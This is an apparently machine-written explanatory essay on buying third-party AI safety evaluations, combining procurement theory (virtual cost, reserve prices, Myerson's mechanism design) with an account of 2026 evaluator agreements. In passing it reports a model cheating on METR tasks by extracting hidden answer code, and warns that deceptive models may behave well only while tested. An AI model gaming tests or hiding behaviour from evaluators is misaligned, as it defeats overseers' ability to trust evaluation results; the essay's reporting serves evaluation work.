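# Buying third-party AI evaluations when cost and capability are both hidden: optimal procurement and the limits of a single index

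## The purchase and what the buyer cannot see

Third-party AI evaluation means hiring an outside person or organisation, called an evaluator, to test an AI system or examine the safety practices of the company that built it. AI companies, governments and funders buy this work, often shortly before a company releases a new model. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their use of outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Economists study such purchases as procurement problems, in which a buyer needs a job done, the possible sellers know things about themselves that the buyer does not, and the buyer must set a rule for choosing and paying one of them.

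Suppose a company plans to release a model in a month, and two evaluators offer to check it for serious flaws first. One asks $200,000 and the other $600,000. The company can't tell from the quotes whether the second evaluator charges more because its staff are better, or because it has a full order book, an expensive office, or a good guess about what the company can afford.

Skilled testing can be expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test responsibly, the company would have to buy details of unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator that reruns a public test avoids this expense. But an evaluator can also spend heavily and still test badly, and buyers have little time to get a second opinion.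 Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks.

### What an evaluator delivers

A capability test measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computer networks or planning laboratory work on viruses. Red-teamers attack a system to find flaws. A safeguard test checks whether a particular protection holds up, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons. Evaluators also review methods without rerunning the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get, and asked outsiders to critique its methods because few had the infrastructure to repeat the work.

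In the broadest version of the job, auditors examine the whole company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want this to include information security, systems that the company uses only internally, and how its managers make safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance, and the higher levels tend to cost more because the auditor accepts less of what the company says without checking it. They also expect that a single auditing organisation will often lack some of the expertise it needs and will have to subcontract. A team that is excellent at breaking safeguards may be a poor judge of a virology test, so an evaluator's capability is meaningful only for a specified job.

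Quality is hard to judge because the buyer usually gets a report of "no serious flaw found", which reads the same whether a strong evaluator searched well or a weak one searched badly. When an evaluator finds a flaw, it can give the company steps to reproduce it, but a report of no serious flaw comes with no such proof.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and evaluators never report flaws that are not there. A strong evaluator finds an existing flaw with probability 0.8, and a weak one with probability 0.2. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a flaw is about 8% if the evaluator is strong and about 26% if it is weak. (With a prior chance π and a detection probability q, the formula is π(1 − q)/(1 − πq).) If the buyer thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be strong or weak, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is about 18%. The buyer also learns very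 little about which type it hired, since the probability that the evaluator is strong falls only from 50% to about 45%.

The figures are invented, but testers' methods do affect results a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on tasks that a model carries out as an agent. In that work, the method testers used to draw out a model's abilities affected the results much more than switching model versions did. METR compared methods, not evaluators, but the choice of method is a good part of what a buyer pays an evaluator for.

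A deceptive model could also receive a clean report. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, warns that such a model, if it can recognise a test, could appear harmless during it and act differently after release.

The buyer also cannot mark every clean report down by a standard amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. But for chemical and biological risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

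Comparing evaluators would help buyers, but the lack of technical standards makes their results difficult to compare, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member AI companies. The same publication says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations omit critical components, such as how much a model's responses to prompts vary.

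### Cost, capability and value

An evaluator's cost, c, is the lowest payment for which it would do the work, including the profit it gives up on other work. A team that would spend $150,000 on salaries and computing and give up $50,000 in profit from another contract has a cost of $200,000, whatever price it quotes. Its capability, q, is the probability that it finds any given serious flaw, so an evaluator with q = 0.8 finds four in five on average.

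An evaluator's type is everything it knows about itself that the buyer does not, which may be its cost, its capability or both. If the buyer can judge an evaluator's capability from its record but cannot see its order book, the type is cost alone.

The buyer does not know c but has some idea of its range. F(c) is the probability that an evaluator's cost is c or less, and f(c) is the corresponding density, which measures how concentrated costs are near c. If every cost between $200,000 and $600,000 is equally likely, then F($300,000) is one quarter and f is constant throughout the range.

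The buyer values the work at v and pays t, so the buyer gains v − t and the evaluator makes a profit of t − c. When the value depends on the evaluator's capability q, it is written v(q). Suppose there is a 30% chance of a flaw that would cost the company $5 million if undetected, and the evaluator's report is the only chance to catch it. Then v(q) is 0.3 × q × $5 million, or $1.2 million for the strong evaluator and $300,000 for the weak one.

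The better offer depends on how price relates to skill, which the buyer cannot tell from the quotations. If price is unrelated to skill, and each evaluator is equally likely to be strong or weak, both are worth $750,000 on average and the company should take the $200,000 offer. If the expensive evaluator is strong and the cheap one is weak, the company should take the expensive offer, which leaves it $600,000 better off, compared with $100,000 for the cheap one.

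### Rules for buying

A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines the winner and payments from bids or reports. Examples are "the lowest bidder wins and receives its bid" and "we offer $400,000 to the first evaluator on our list".

Any mechanism has to satisfy a participation constraint, which means that an evaluator will not take part if it expects a loss. For example, an evaluator whose cost is $300,000 will turn down an offer of $250,000.

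A mechanism is incentive compatible if no type of evaluator can gain by claiming to be another type. If the buyer pays the winner the cost it reports, the mechanism is not incentive compatible, because an evaluator with a cost of $200,000 would do better to report $300,000 whenever that report still wins. The buyer can fix this by choosing the lowest report and paying the winner the second-lowest. An evaluator's report then affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it wins, so it has no reason to misreport its cost.

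The buyer pays extra to get bidders to report their costs honestly. If the two lowest costs are $200,000 and $300,000, the winner receives $300,000 and keeps $100,000. This $100,000 is an information rent, the amount by which a winner's payment exceeds its cost because the buyer does not know that cost.

In symbols, let p(r) be the probability that an evaluator wins after reporting a cost of r, and t(r) its average payment if it wins. Incentive compatibility requires, for every true cost c and every possible report r,

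p(c)(t(c) − c) ≥ p(r)(t(r) − c),

and the participation constraint requires the left-hand side to be at least zero.

Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example of why rents are hard to avoid. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each value has even odds, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. This rule rewards lying, even though it looks fair. A seller with a value of $0 who answers honestly expects $30, since the price is equally likely to be $10 or $50. By claiming $80, the seller loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, and so expects $45.

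Myerson's fix changes the cases where only one of the two is eager to trade. In those cases, the trade goes ahead only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant party with no gain. An eager party who poses as reluctant now risks losing the deal, so being honest is as good as lying. But the eager seller still expects a profit of $33.33, and with probability 1/12 the two miss a trade that would have benefited both.

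An evaluator with a low cost can claim a high one to get a higher price. The buyer can make that claim less attractive by leaving the evaluator a profit when it is honest, or by less often hiring evaluators that report a high cost. Virtual cost, the central idea of the theory when only cost is hidden, quantifies the trade-off between the two.

### The revelation principle

A buyer could design countless mechanisms, with several rounds of bidding, entry fees or secret reserve prices. The revelation principle lets the buyer consider only those in which the buyer asks evaluators for their types and gives them no reason to lie. If any mechanism produces a result when every evaluator acts in its own best interest, one of these produces the same result.

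The proof has the buyer calculate the bids that the evaluators would otherwise choose themselves. In an example with two evaluators, each one's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $200,000 and $600,000, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. Each does best to bid halfway between its own cost and $600,000, provided the other does the same. An evaluator with a cost of $300,000 therefore bids $450,000, wins three times in four and expects a profit of $112,500. The buyer could instead ask for costs and calculate the bids by the same rule. If the same evaluator then reports $400,000, the buyer enters a bid of $500,000 for it, which wins half the time, and its expected profit falls to $100,000. A report of $200,000 also yields $100,000. A false report has the same effect as a different bid in the original auction, so it can't raise the evaluator's expected profit above what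 its best bid already gave.

Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it later in the decade (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, used it to find the best way to sell one object to bidders whose valuations the seller does not know. A buyer of evaluations faces the same problem, with the evaluators' costs hidden instead of the bidders' valuations. We keep Myerson's main assumptions that the buyer knows the cost distribution F, the evaluators' costs are independent of one another, and everyone cares only about expected gain.

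The principle does not imply that evaluators will be honest under whatever rule a company uses. It guarantees only that the good result is one possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing only their own actions. The same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out.

### Hidden type and hidden effort

A team without a virologist will miss certain flaws however hard it works, and a team with one may still spend two days on the job instead of ten. Economists call the problem of hidden expertise (or "hidden type") adverse selection and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard. In Myerson's lecture, these correspond to getting people to share information honestly and getting them to act as agreed when no one can easily watch.

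Buyers of evaluations face both hidden effort and hidden type. Brundage and colleagues fear that loose standards would lead auditors to cut corners, which is a problem of hidden effort. The rest of the discussion mainly concerns hidden type, because supervision cannot give a team skill it lacks.

OpenAI rules out any payment that depends on an assessment's results, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same rule to protect auditors' independence. The payment t therefore normally depends on the bids and the agreed work. The buyer usually cannot reward skill and diligence by paying for each flaw found, and has to identify skilled evaluators in some other way.

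### Four situations

How far bids can guide the buyer depends on how capability relates to cost and on whether the buyer can get at capability directly.

| Situation | What the buyer knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only cost is hidden | Each evaluator's q, and so v | Two evaluators have long records on the same test, and one has idle staff |
| Capability is hidden but tied to cost | That a higher c means a higher q | The best testers have well-paid alternatives, so good teams are expensive |
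| Cost and capability are separate secrets | Neither, and c does not settle q | Of two teams with the same cost, one is excellent and one is poor |
| Capability can be promised or tested | Something about q from a contract or a trial | The buyer plants a flaw and sees who finds it |

When only cost is hidden, a low bid is good for the buyer. If capability is also hidden and rises with cost, a low bid still saves money but suggests a weaker test. Myerson's 1981 paper draws a related distinction using a painting. A bidder may privately like the painting more than others do, or may know whether it is an old master or a copy, but only knowledge of its authenticity would change what it is worth to anyone else. An evaluator's cost is like that knowledge when it reveals capability, because learning c would change the buyer's estimate of v.

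Cost and capability are harder to deal with when they are separate secrets. An evaluator's profit, t − c, does not depend on its capability q. Two evaluators with the same cost but very different skill will therefore prefer the same offers, and no menu of prices will give the skilled one a reason to choose differently. A promise or a test can separate them if the skilled evaluator can keep the promise more cheaply or pass the test more often. The buyer can also use this remedy in any other situation where capability is hidden, though it takes time and money. Whether the buyer needs it depends first on whether skilled evaluators in the market actually cost more.

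## Who evaluates frontier AI, who pays, and whether skill costs more

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced six agreements to place outside evaluators inside the two companies. The evaluators range from a global consultancy to nonprofit research groups, and their money comes from clients, donors or both. The terms make it fairly clear who pays for this work, but much less clear whether better evaluators cost more.

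### Anthropic's agreements

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy Accenture will send embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers evaluating and red-teaming models, testing safeguards, and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January, when it was a British start-up with about 400 staff and close ties to the British government, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

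Anthropic funds the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, when announcing the deal, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That figure is planned spending on capacity, so it can't be used to work out the price of an evaluation. The staff, software and tests that Accenture pays for now could serve other clients later.

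Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors apparently expected the partnership to earn more than it cost. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and Anthropic had announced an earlier deal to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Whatever their effect on Accenture's independence, these ties could lower the fee it needs, because the evaluation work may help the rest of its business.

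Anthropic's second agreement is with METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Curi reported that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

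An early example shows how little outsiders can learn about an evaluator's skill from its published work. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A future buyer can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check how well METR reached them.

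### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

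Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, a total of two person-years of work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power, according to its description of the project, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

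METR is due to carry out two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model's successful attempts. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. The second assessment, for which there is only a preliminary agreement, covers the systems that monitor models for bad behaviour.

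Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to help monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI benefits partly from better training, and a count of the flaws found would understate the value of hiring Goodfire.

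The fourth agreement has unusually detailed public terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also see their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before answering. The agreement bars it from publishing results on internal-only models. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. The two plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

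Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. This fits a policy OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI offers compensation to every third-party assessor, and some decline it. Compensation can be direct payment, free use of models, or both. The policy leaves open whether Apollo Research and Goodfire accepted money for the pilot.

### Donors and governments

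Evaluators that refuse the laboratories' money need other funding. The online reference Longterm Wiki lists $17 million for METR through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, and a total of $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. Accenture plans to invest an average of almost twelve times that $17 million each year. Yet METR is the only evaluator included in both laboratories' new agreements, so an evaluator apparently does not need a large budget to be in demand.

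Governments also pay for evaluation, sometimes by employing the evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) credits AISI with immense technical expertise. But after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, AISI could not properly test whether the final version of them worked. An evaluator's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends on both its skill and what the developer lets it test.

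An evaluator's access and time affect its measured capability, q. If AISI misses a flaw in a configuration it never got to test, its record looks worse even though its staff are just as skilled. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under different terms, and could have a different q in each place. Buyers can compare evaluators' skill fairly only if each had the same access and time.

### Why a price of zero is not a cost of zero

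OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, but Transluce still has to pay its staff. Suppose it sends four people, each earning $250,000 a year (both figures are invented). Six weeks of their salaries come to about $115,000, before any spending on management or preparation, and someone other than OpenAI has to cover that amount. The four people also cannot investigate another company's models during those six weeks, and that work is lost even if nobody would have paid for it.

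Donations lower the payment an evaluator needs from the buyer. Let r be the full expense of a job, including the value of other work given up, and s the part that donors cover. The evaluator's cost, c, is then r − s. Suppose a strong nonprofit has a full expense of $600,000 and donors cover $450,000, so it can accept $150,000 from the buyer. A weaker commercial rival has a full expense of $200,000 and no donors, so it needs the whole amount from the buyer. The stronger evaluator can therefore accept $50,000 less than its rival, even though its full expense is three times as high.

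Some staff also subsidise the buyer by taking lower salaries because they care about the work. If Apollo Research's six people could each earn $500,000 a year at an AI company but accept half that, their four months cost $500,000 in salaries instead of $1 million. (These salaries are also invented.) Apollo could then accept a lower fee, even though its staff would be no less skilled.

A buyer cannot infer even r − s from a zero price. An evaluator that refuses laboratories' money on principle charges the same whether donors have covered its expenses comfortably or barely. It can also ask for things other than money. Transluce negotiated access to non-public material, editorial control of its report, and the right to reveal which requests for access OpenAI declined. For such an evaluator, more money may be a poor substitute for more access. A price-only auction could not rank two evaluators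 that both charge nothing, or reveal which of them would refuse the job under worse conditions.

An evaluator that charges no fee may cost the buyer more than one that does. If the free evaluator needs $300,000 of the buyer's computing and staff time, the buyer spends more than it would on a rival that charges $200,000 and needs $50,000 of support.

### Why better evaluators might cost more

AI companies and evaluators hire from the same small group of people. According to Curi, companies and safety officials argue that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models, and one Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Longterm Wiki. To hire such people, an evaluator has to match a laboratory's salary or offer something else they value.

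The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz. This is the clearest sign that a laboratory may put a very high value on an evaluator's skills. But the price was for the whole company, including its software and future business, so it is a poor guide to what Goodfire's researchers would cost for a few months. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

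Good tests are expensive too, partly because more capable models require harder ones. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to establish an upper limit to its abilities from testing alone. METR instead relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. New tasks for a cybersecurity test can also require expensive unpublished vulnerabilities, as in EquiStamp's case.

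Careful testing also takes work that an evaluator can easily skip. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator that ran the same tasks without checking for cheating would have reported a figure about 24 times as high.

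Even with extra care, METR did not consider any of its numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A buyer who wanted to grade evaluators on accuracy would have had no reliable figure to compare their results with.

Evaluators who handle secrets also need good security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security afterward. A team that never receives confidential material can avoid much of this expense, but it will miss flaws that can be found only with such material.

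### Why the link might be weak or even negative

Most of this evidence shows that a given evaluator has to spend more to run a better test. It does not show that a more skilled evaluator costs more than a less skilled one for the same job, which is the comparison a buyer faces when choosing between bids.

Skilled testers may charge more per day but need fewer days. Suppose a strong tester costs $2,400 a day and finds a flaw in four days, while a weaker one costs $1,200 a day and needs ten days to find the same flaw. Finding it costs $9,600 with the strong tester and $12,000 with the weaker one. If the contract instead specifies a fixed period, as Apollo Research's does, the strong tester costs twice as much. The link between cost and skill therefore depends partly on whether the buyer pays for time or for a defined result.

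A good evaluator can be cheap because of what it has already spent. If it has spent $1 million on a set of hard tasks, running them on one more model costs only staff time and computing. The $1 million isn't part of the cost of the next job, because turning the job down wouldn't recover it. A newcomer without any tasks would have to build them first, so it could be both worse and more expensive. This advantage lasts until models outgrow the tasks, as Mythos 5 largely did with METR's.

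Donations can weaken the link further or reverse it. If donors favour evaluators with good reputations, and those reputations are deserved, the most skilled teams get the largest subsidies and can accept the lowest fees. Donors could also choose badly and support a weak evaluator that would fail if it relied on fees alone.

A large consultancy can be expensive because of its offices, sales staff and well-known name, which have little to do with finding flaws. Strengths other than research skill can also justify a high fee. Anthropic chose Accenture partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which could help it find flaws that a research laboratory would overlook. Faculty's specialists may also be excellent. The billion-dollar investment is no evidence either way, since the two companies announced it before the partnership had produced results.

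### What the evidence can support

Even if every price were public, contracts alone could give a misleading picture of how skill relates to cost. Suppose the two are unrelated, and four kinds of evaluator are equally common: cheap and weak, cheap and strong, expensive and weak, and expensive and strong. As in the earlier example, evaluators cost $200,000 or $600,000, and are worth $300,000 to the buyer if weak and $1.2 million if strong. A buyer that can recognise skill, and pays each evaluator its cost, would hire any of them except the expensive, weak kind, on which it would lose $300,000. Among evaluators with contracts, half of the cheap ones and all of the expensive ones would then be strong. An analyst who looked only at the contracts would wrongly conclude that skill rises with cost across the market.

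Even if skill rises with cost, it may rise too little to justify a higher price. In the same example, a strong evaluator is worth $900,000 more than a weak one, so paying an extra $400,000 makes sense only if the expensive evaluator is at least 44 percentage points more likely to be strong. If 60% of expensive evaluators and 40% of cheap ones are strong, the expensive evaluator is worth only $180,000 more on average.

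To measure the link between skill and cost, someone would have to give several evaluators the same system, with the same access and the same deliberately planted flaws, and record what each one spent and found. The public figures measure other things. Accenture's $1 billion is an investment, Transluce's zero is a price, and METR's $17 million is a donation that can support many jobs.

More skilled evaluators plausibly cost more among those that depend on fees, compete with laboratories for staff, and sell a fixed period of work. This link is much less certain across the whole market, where some of the evaluators in greatest demand take no money from the companies they test. A buyer choosing between a subsidised nonprofit and a commercial firm could well find that the better team is cheaper. We can still only guess how often this happens, and how much skill an extra $100,000 buys when it does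 not.

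## Virtual cost: the best way to buy when only cost is hidden

Skill matters little in some evaluation jobs. If a company wants an outsider to rerun a published test under a fixed protocol, several evaluators may do it about equally well, and the buyer's main concern is to avoid overpaying. The work is then worth the same amount, v, whoever does it, and an evaluator's type is just its cost.

Myerson (1981) analyzed how to sell to bidders who gain by understating what they would pay. His argument also applies to buying from evaluators, with the signs reversed, because evaluators gain by overstating their costs. *All-receive procurement auctions* (Loertscher, Marx and Rey, 2025) sets out the buying version in full.

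### How rents depend on the chance of winning

As before, p(c) is an evaluator's chance of winning and t(c) is its average payment if it wins. An honest evaluator expects a profit of U(c) = p(c)(t(c) − c).

Compare an evaluator whose cost is $300,000 with one whose cost is $400,000. The cheaper evaluator could report $400,000. It would then win as often as the expensive one, at the same price, and keep an extra $100,000 each time. To keep it honest, the buyer must leave it at least that much more profit. The expensive evaluator could also report $300,000, and this limits the difference from the other side. For any two costs c < d,

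(d − c)p(d) ≤ U(c) − U(d) ≤ (d − c)p(c).

It follows that p(d) can't exceed p(c), so the chance of winning can't rise with cost. No payments can make evaluators honest under a rule that hires expensive types more often than cheap ones.

The same inequality determines profits. If we divide it by d − c and let d approach c, we find that U falls at the rate p(c) as cost rises. Adding up these changes from c to the highest possible cost, C, gives

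U(c) = U(C) + ∫ p(x) dx, with x running from c to C.

Economists call this step the envelope argument. The buyer sets U(C) to zero because the most expensive type will take part without a profit. Every other type's profit then depends only on how often types with higher costs would win.

We can use the formula to check our result for the earlier auction, in which two evaluators had costs between $200,000 and $600,000 and the winner received its own bid. An evaluator with a cost of x wins that auction with probability ($600,000 − x)/$400,000. Integrating this probability from $300,000 to $600,000 gives an expected profit of $112,500 for an evaluator with a cost of $300,000, which matches the profit we found from its best bid. Any other rule that always hires the cheaper evaluator, and leaves no profit for an evaluator with a cost of $600,000, also gives the $300,000 evaluator $112,500 on average.

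### From rents to virtual cost

The buyer's average payment to an evaluator covers the evaluator's average cost plus its average profit. To find the average profit, we weight U(c) by the density f(c) and add up over all costs. Each p(x) then appears once for every cost below x, and those costs have a total probability of F(x). Integration by parts turns this observation into

∫ U(c)f(c) dc = ∫ p(c)F(c) dc.

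Adding the evaluator's average cost, ∫ c p(c)f(c) dc, gives the buyer's average payment:

∫ p(c)[c + F(c)/f(c)]f(c) dc.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual cost, which is the evaluator's own cost plus the extra rent the buyer must pay cheaper types if it hires this type. On average, the buyer pays the virtual cost of whoever it hires.

An example with one evaluator shows where the second term comes from. Suppose the evaluator's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the buyer raises its offer from $300,000 to $310,000. The chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 31%, and the average payment from $90,000 to $96,100. The buyer spends another $6,100 for one more percentage point, or $610,000 per additional hire. This is more than the $310,000 offer because the buyer also pays $10,000 more to every type that would have accepted $300,000. *The Simple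 Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) uses this kind of reasoning to translate Myerson's theory into ordinary price theory. In those terms, virtual cost is the marginal cost to a buyer large enough to affect the price it pays.

With several evaluators, the buyer gains, on average, v minus the winner's virtual cost, counting zero when nobody wins. For each set of reported costs, the buyer therefore does best by hiring the evaluator with the lowest virtual cost if that virtual cost is below v, and nobody otherwise. If all evaluators have the same cost distribution and virtual cost rises with cost, the buyer hires the cheapest evaluator, provided its cost is below a reserve price r, where r + F(r)/f(r) = v.

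The buyer can pay the winner the highest cost it could have reported and still won, which is the lower of the second-lowest report and the reserve price. Each evaluator then does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the others report.

### Two evaluators and a reserve price

Suppose two evaluators have independent costs, each spread evenly between $0 and $1 million, and the work is worth $1 million. With cost c in millions of dollars, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so virtual cost is 2c. This equals the value of the work at c = 1/2, so the best reserve price is $500,000.

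With probability 1/4, both costs exceed the reserve price and the buyer hires nobody. With probability 1/2, only one evaluator's cost is below it, so the buyer pays $500,000 and gains $500,000. With probability 1/4, both costs are below it, and the buyer pays the higher of the two, which averages $333,000, for an average gain of $667,000. The expected gain is 1/2 × $500,000 + 1/4 × $667,000, or about $417,000.

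Without a reserve price, the buyer always hires someone and pays the higher cost, which averages $667,000, so its expected gain is 1/3, or about $333,000. In *Optimal Mechanisms*, Hartline (2013) finds the same gains for a seller facing two bidders: 5/12 with a reserve price and 1/3 without.

The best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of evaluators. If a second evaluator's cost is below it, competition sets the price and the reserve has no effect. Otherwise, the buyer faces the same choice as with a single evaluator. But the table shows that the reserve price matters less as more evaluators compete.

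| Rule | Chance of hiring nobody | Buyer's average gain | Evaluators' average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators, no reserve | 0% | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Two evaluators, $500,000 reserve | 25% | $417,000 | $167,000 |
| Three evaluators, no reserve | 0% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Three evaluators, $500,000 reserve | 12.5% | $531,000 | $172,000 |

A third evaluator is worth more to the buyer than the best possible reserve price. *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) proves a more general result for sellers, that under reasonable assumptions an auction with one more bidder and no reserve price beats the best mechanism without that bidder. A buyer that dislikes the risk of ending up without an evaluation could therefore focus on finding another qualified bidder. However, the working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* points out that the model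 leaves out how to attract one, which is a serious gap in a market with so few qualified evaluators.

The buyer also has some freedom in how it pays. Loertscher and colleagues propose an auction in which every evaluator that bids no more than a preset limit is paid its bid, and the highest of these bidders does the work. Evaluators with lower costs bid higher because they are more likely to have to do the job. In our example, an evaluator with a cost of $200,000 would bid $355,000 and receive that amount whether or not it did the work. The buyer would still spend $333,000 on average, as with the $500,000 reserve price.

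Such payments could help small evaluators survive a period without work. But an evaluator with a cost of $500,000 would receive only $250,000 even when it had to do the job, so it would have a strong reason to walk away or cut corners on the safety tests.

### When a missing evaluation harms others

A reserve price makes the buyer turn away evaluators it could profitably hire. If both evaluators' costs are $600,000, hiring either one at cost would leave the buyer $400,000 better off. But a buyer that is willing to pay $600,000 also has to pay more when costs are low, because low-cost evaluators can claim to have high costs. The reserve price reduces the average payment when the buyer hires from $667,000 to $444,000.

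In the example with two evaluators, the reserve price gains the buyer $83,000 but costs the evaluators $167,000 in total. People outside the transaction may also lose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists increased public trust among the benefits of third-party evaluation, and users benefit if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw before release. If releasing a model without an evaluation causes outsiders an expected $1 million of harm, a 25% chance of hiring nobody costs them $250,000 on average, three times what the buyer gains from the reserve price.

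A government or funder that cares about this harm should add it to the value of the work. If the harm is $500,000, the work is worth $1.5 million in total. The best reserve price then rises to $750,000, and the chance of hiring nobody falls to about 6%. If the harm is $1 million or more, the buyer should accept any cost in the range.

A public buyer may also care about evaluators' profits. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, considers a buyer that puts a weight w on its own gain and 1 − w on the combined gain of buyer and sellers. The virtual surplus becomes

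v − c − wF(c)/f(c).

With w = 1/2 and no harm to outsiders, the reserve price in our example is about $667,000, and the buyer has an 11% chance of hiring nobody. With w = 0, the buyer treats a payment to an evaluator as just a transfer and hires whenever the work is worth more than it costs.

These calculations assume that the company releases the model even if it finds no evaluator. If it delays the release instead, outsiders avoid the harm, but the company loses money while it waits. That loss belongs in v, because hiring an evaluator would prevent it. If v reaches $2 million, the best reserve price is $1 million and no longer excludes anyone. A law that required an evaluation before release could have the same effect. It would ensure that the evaluation happens, but evaluators would earn more because the company would have less bargaining power.

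### When virtual cost falls as cost rises

Economists call a cost distribution regular if virtual cost rises with actual cost across the whole range. An even spread of costs is regular, and so is a bell-shaped one. But the distribution may not be regular in a market that mixes subsidised nonprofits with commercial firms.

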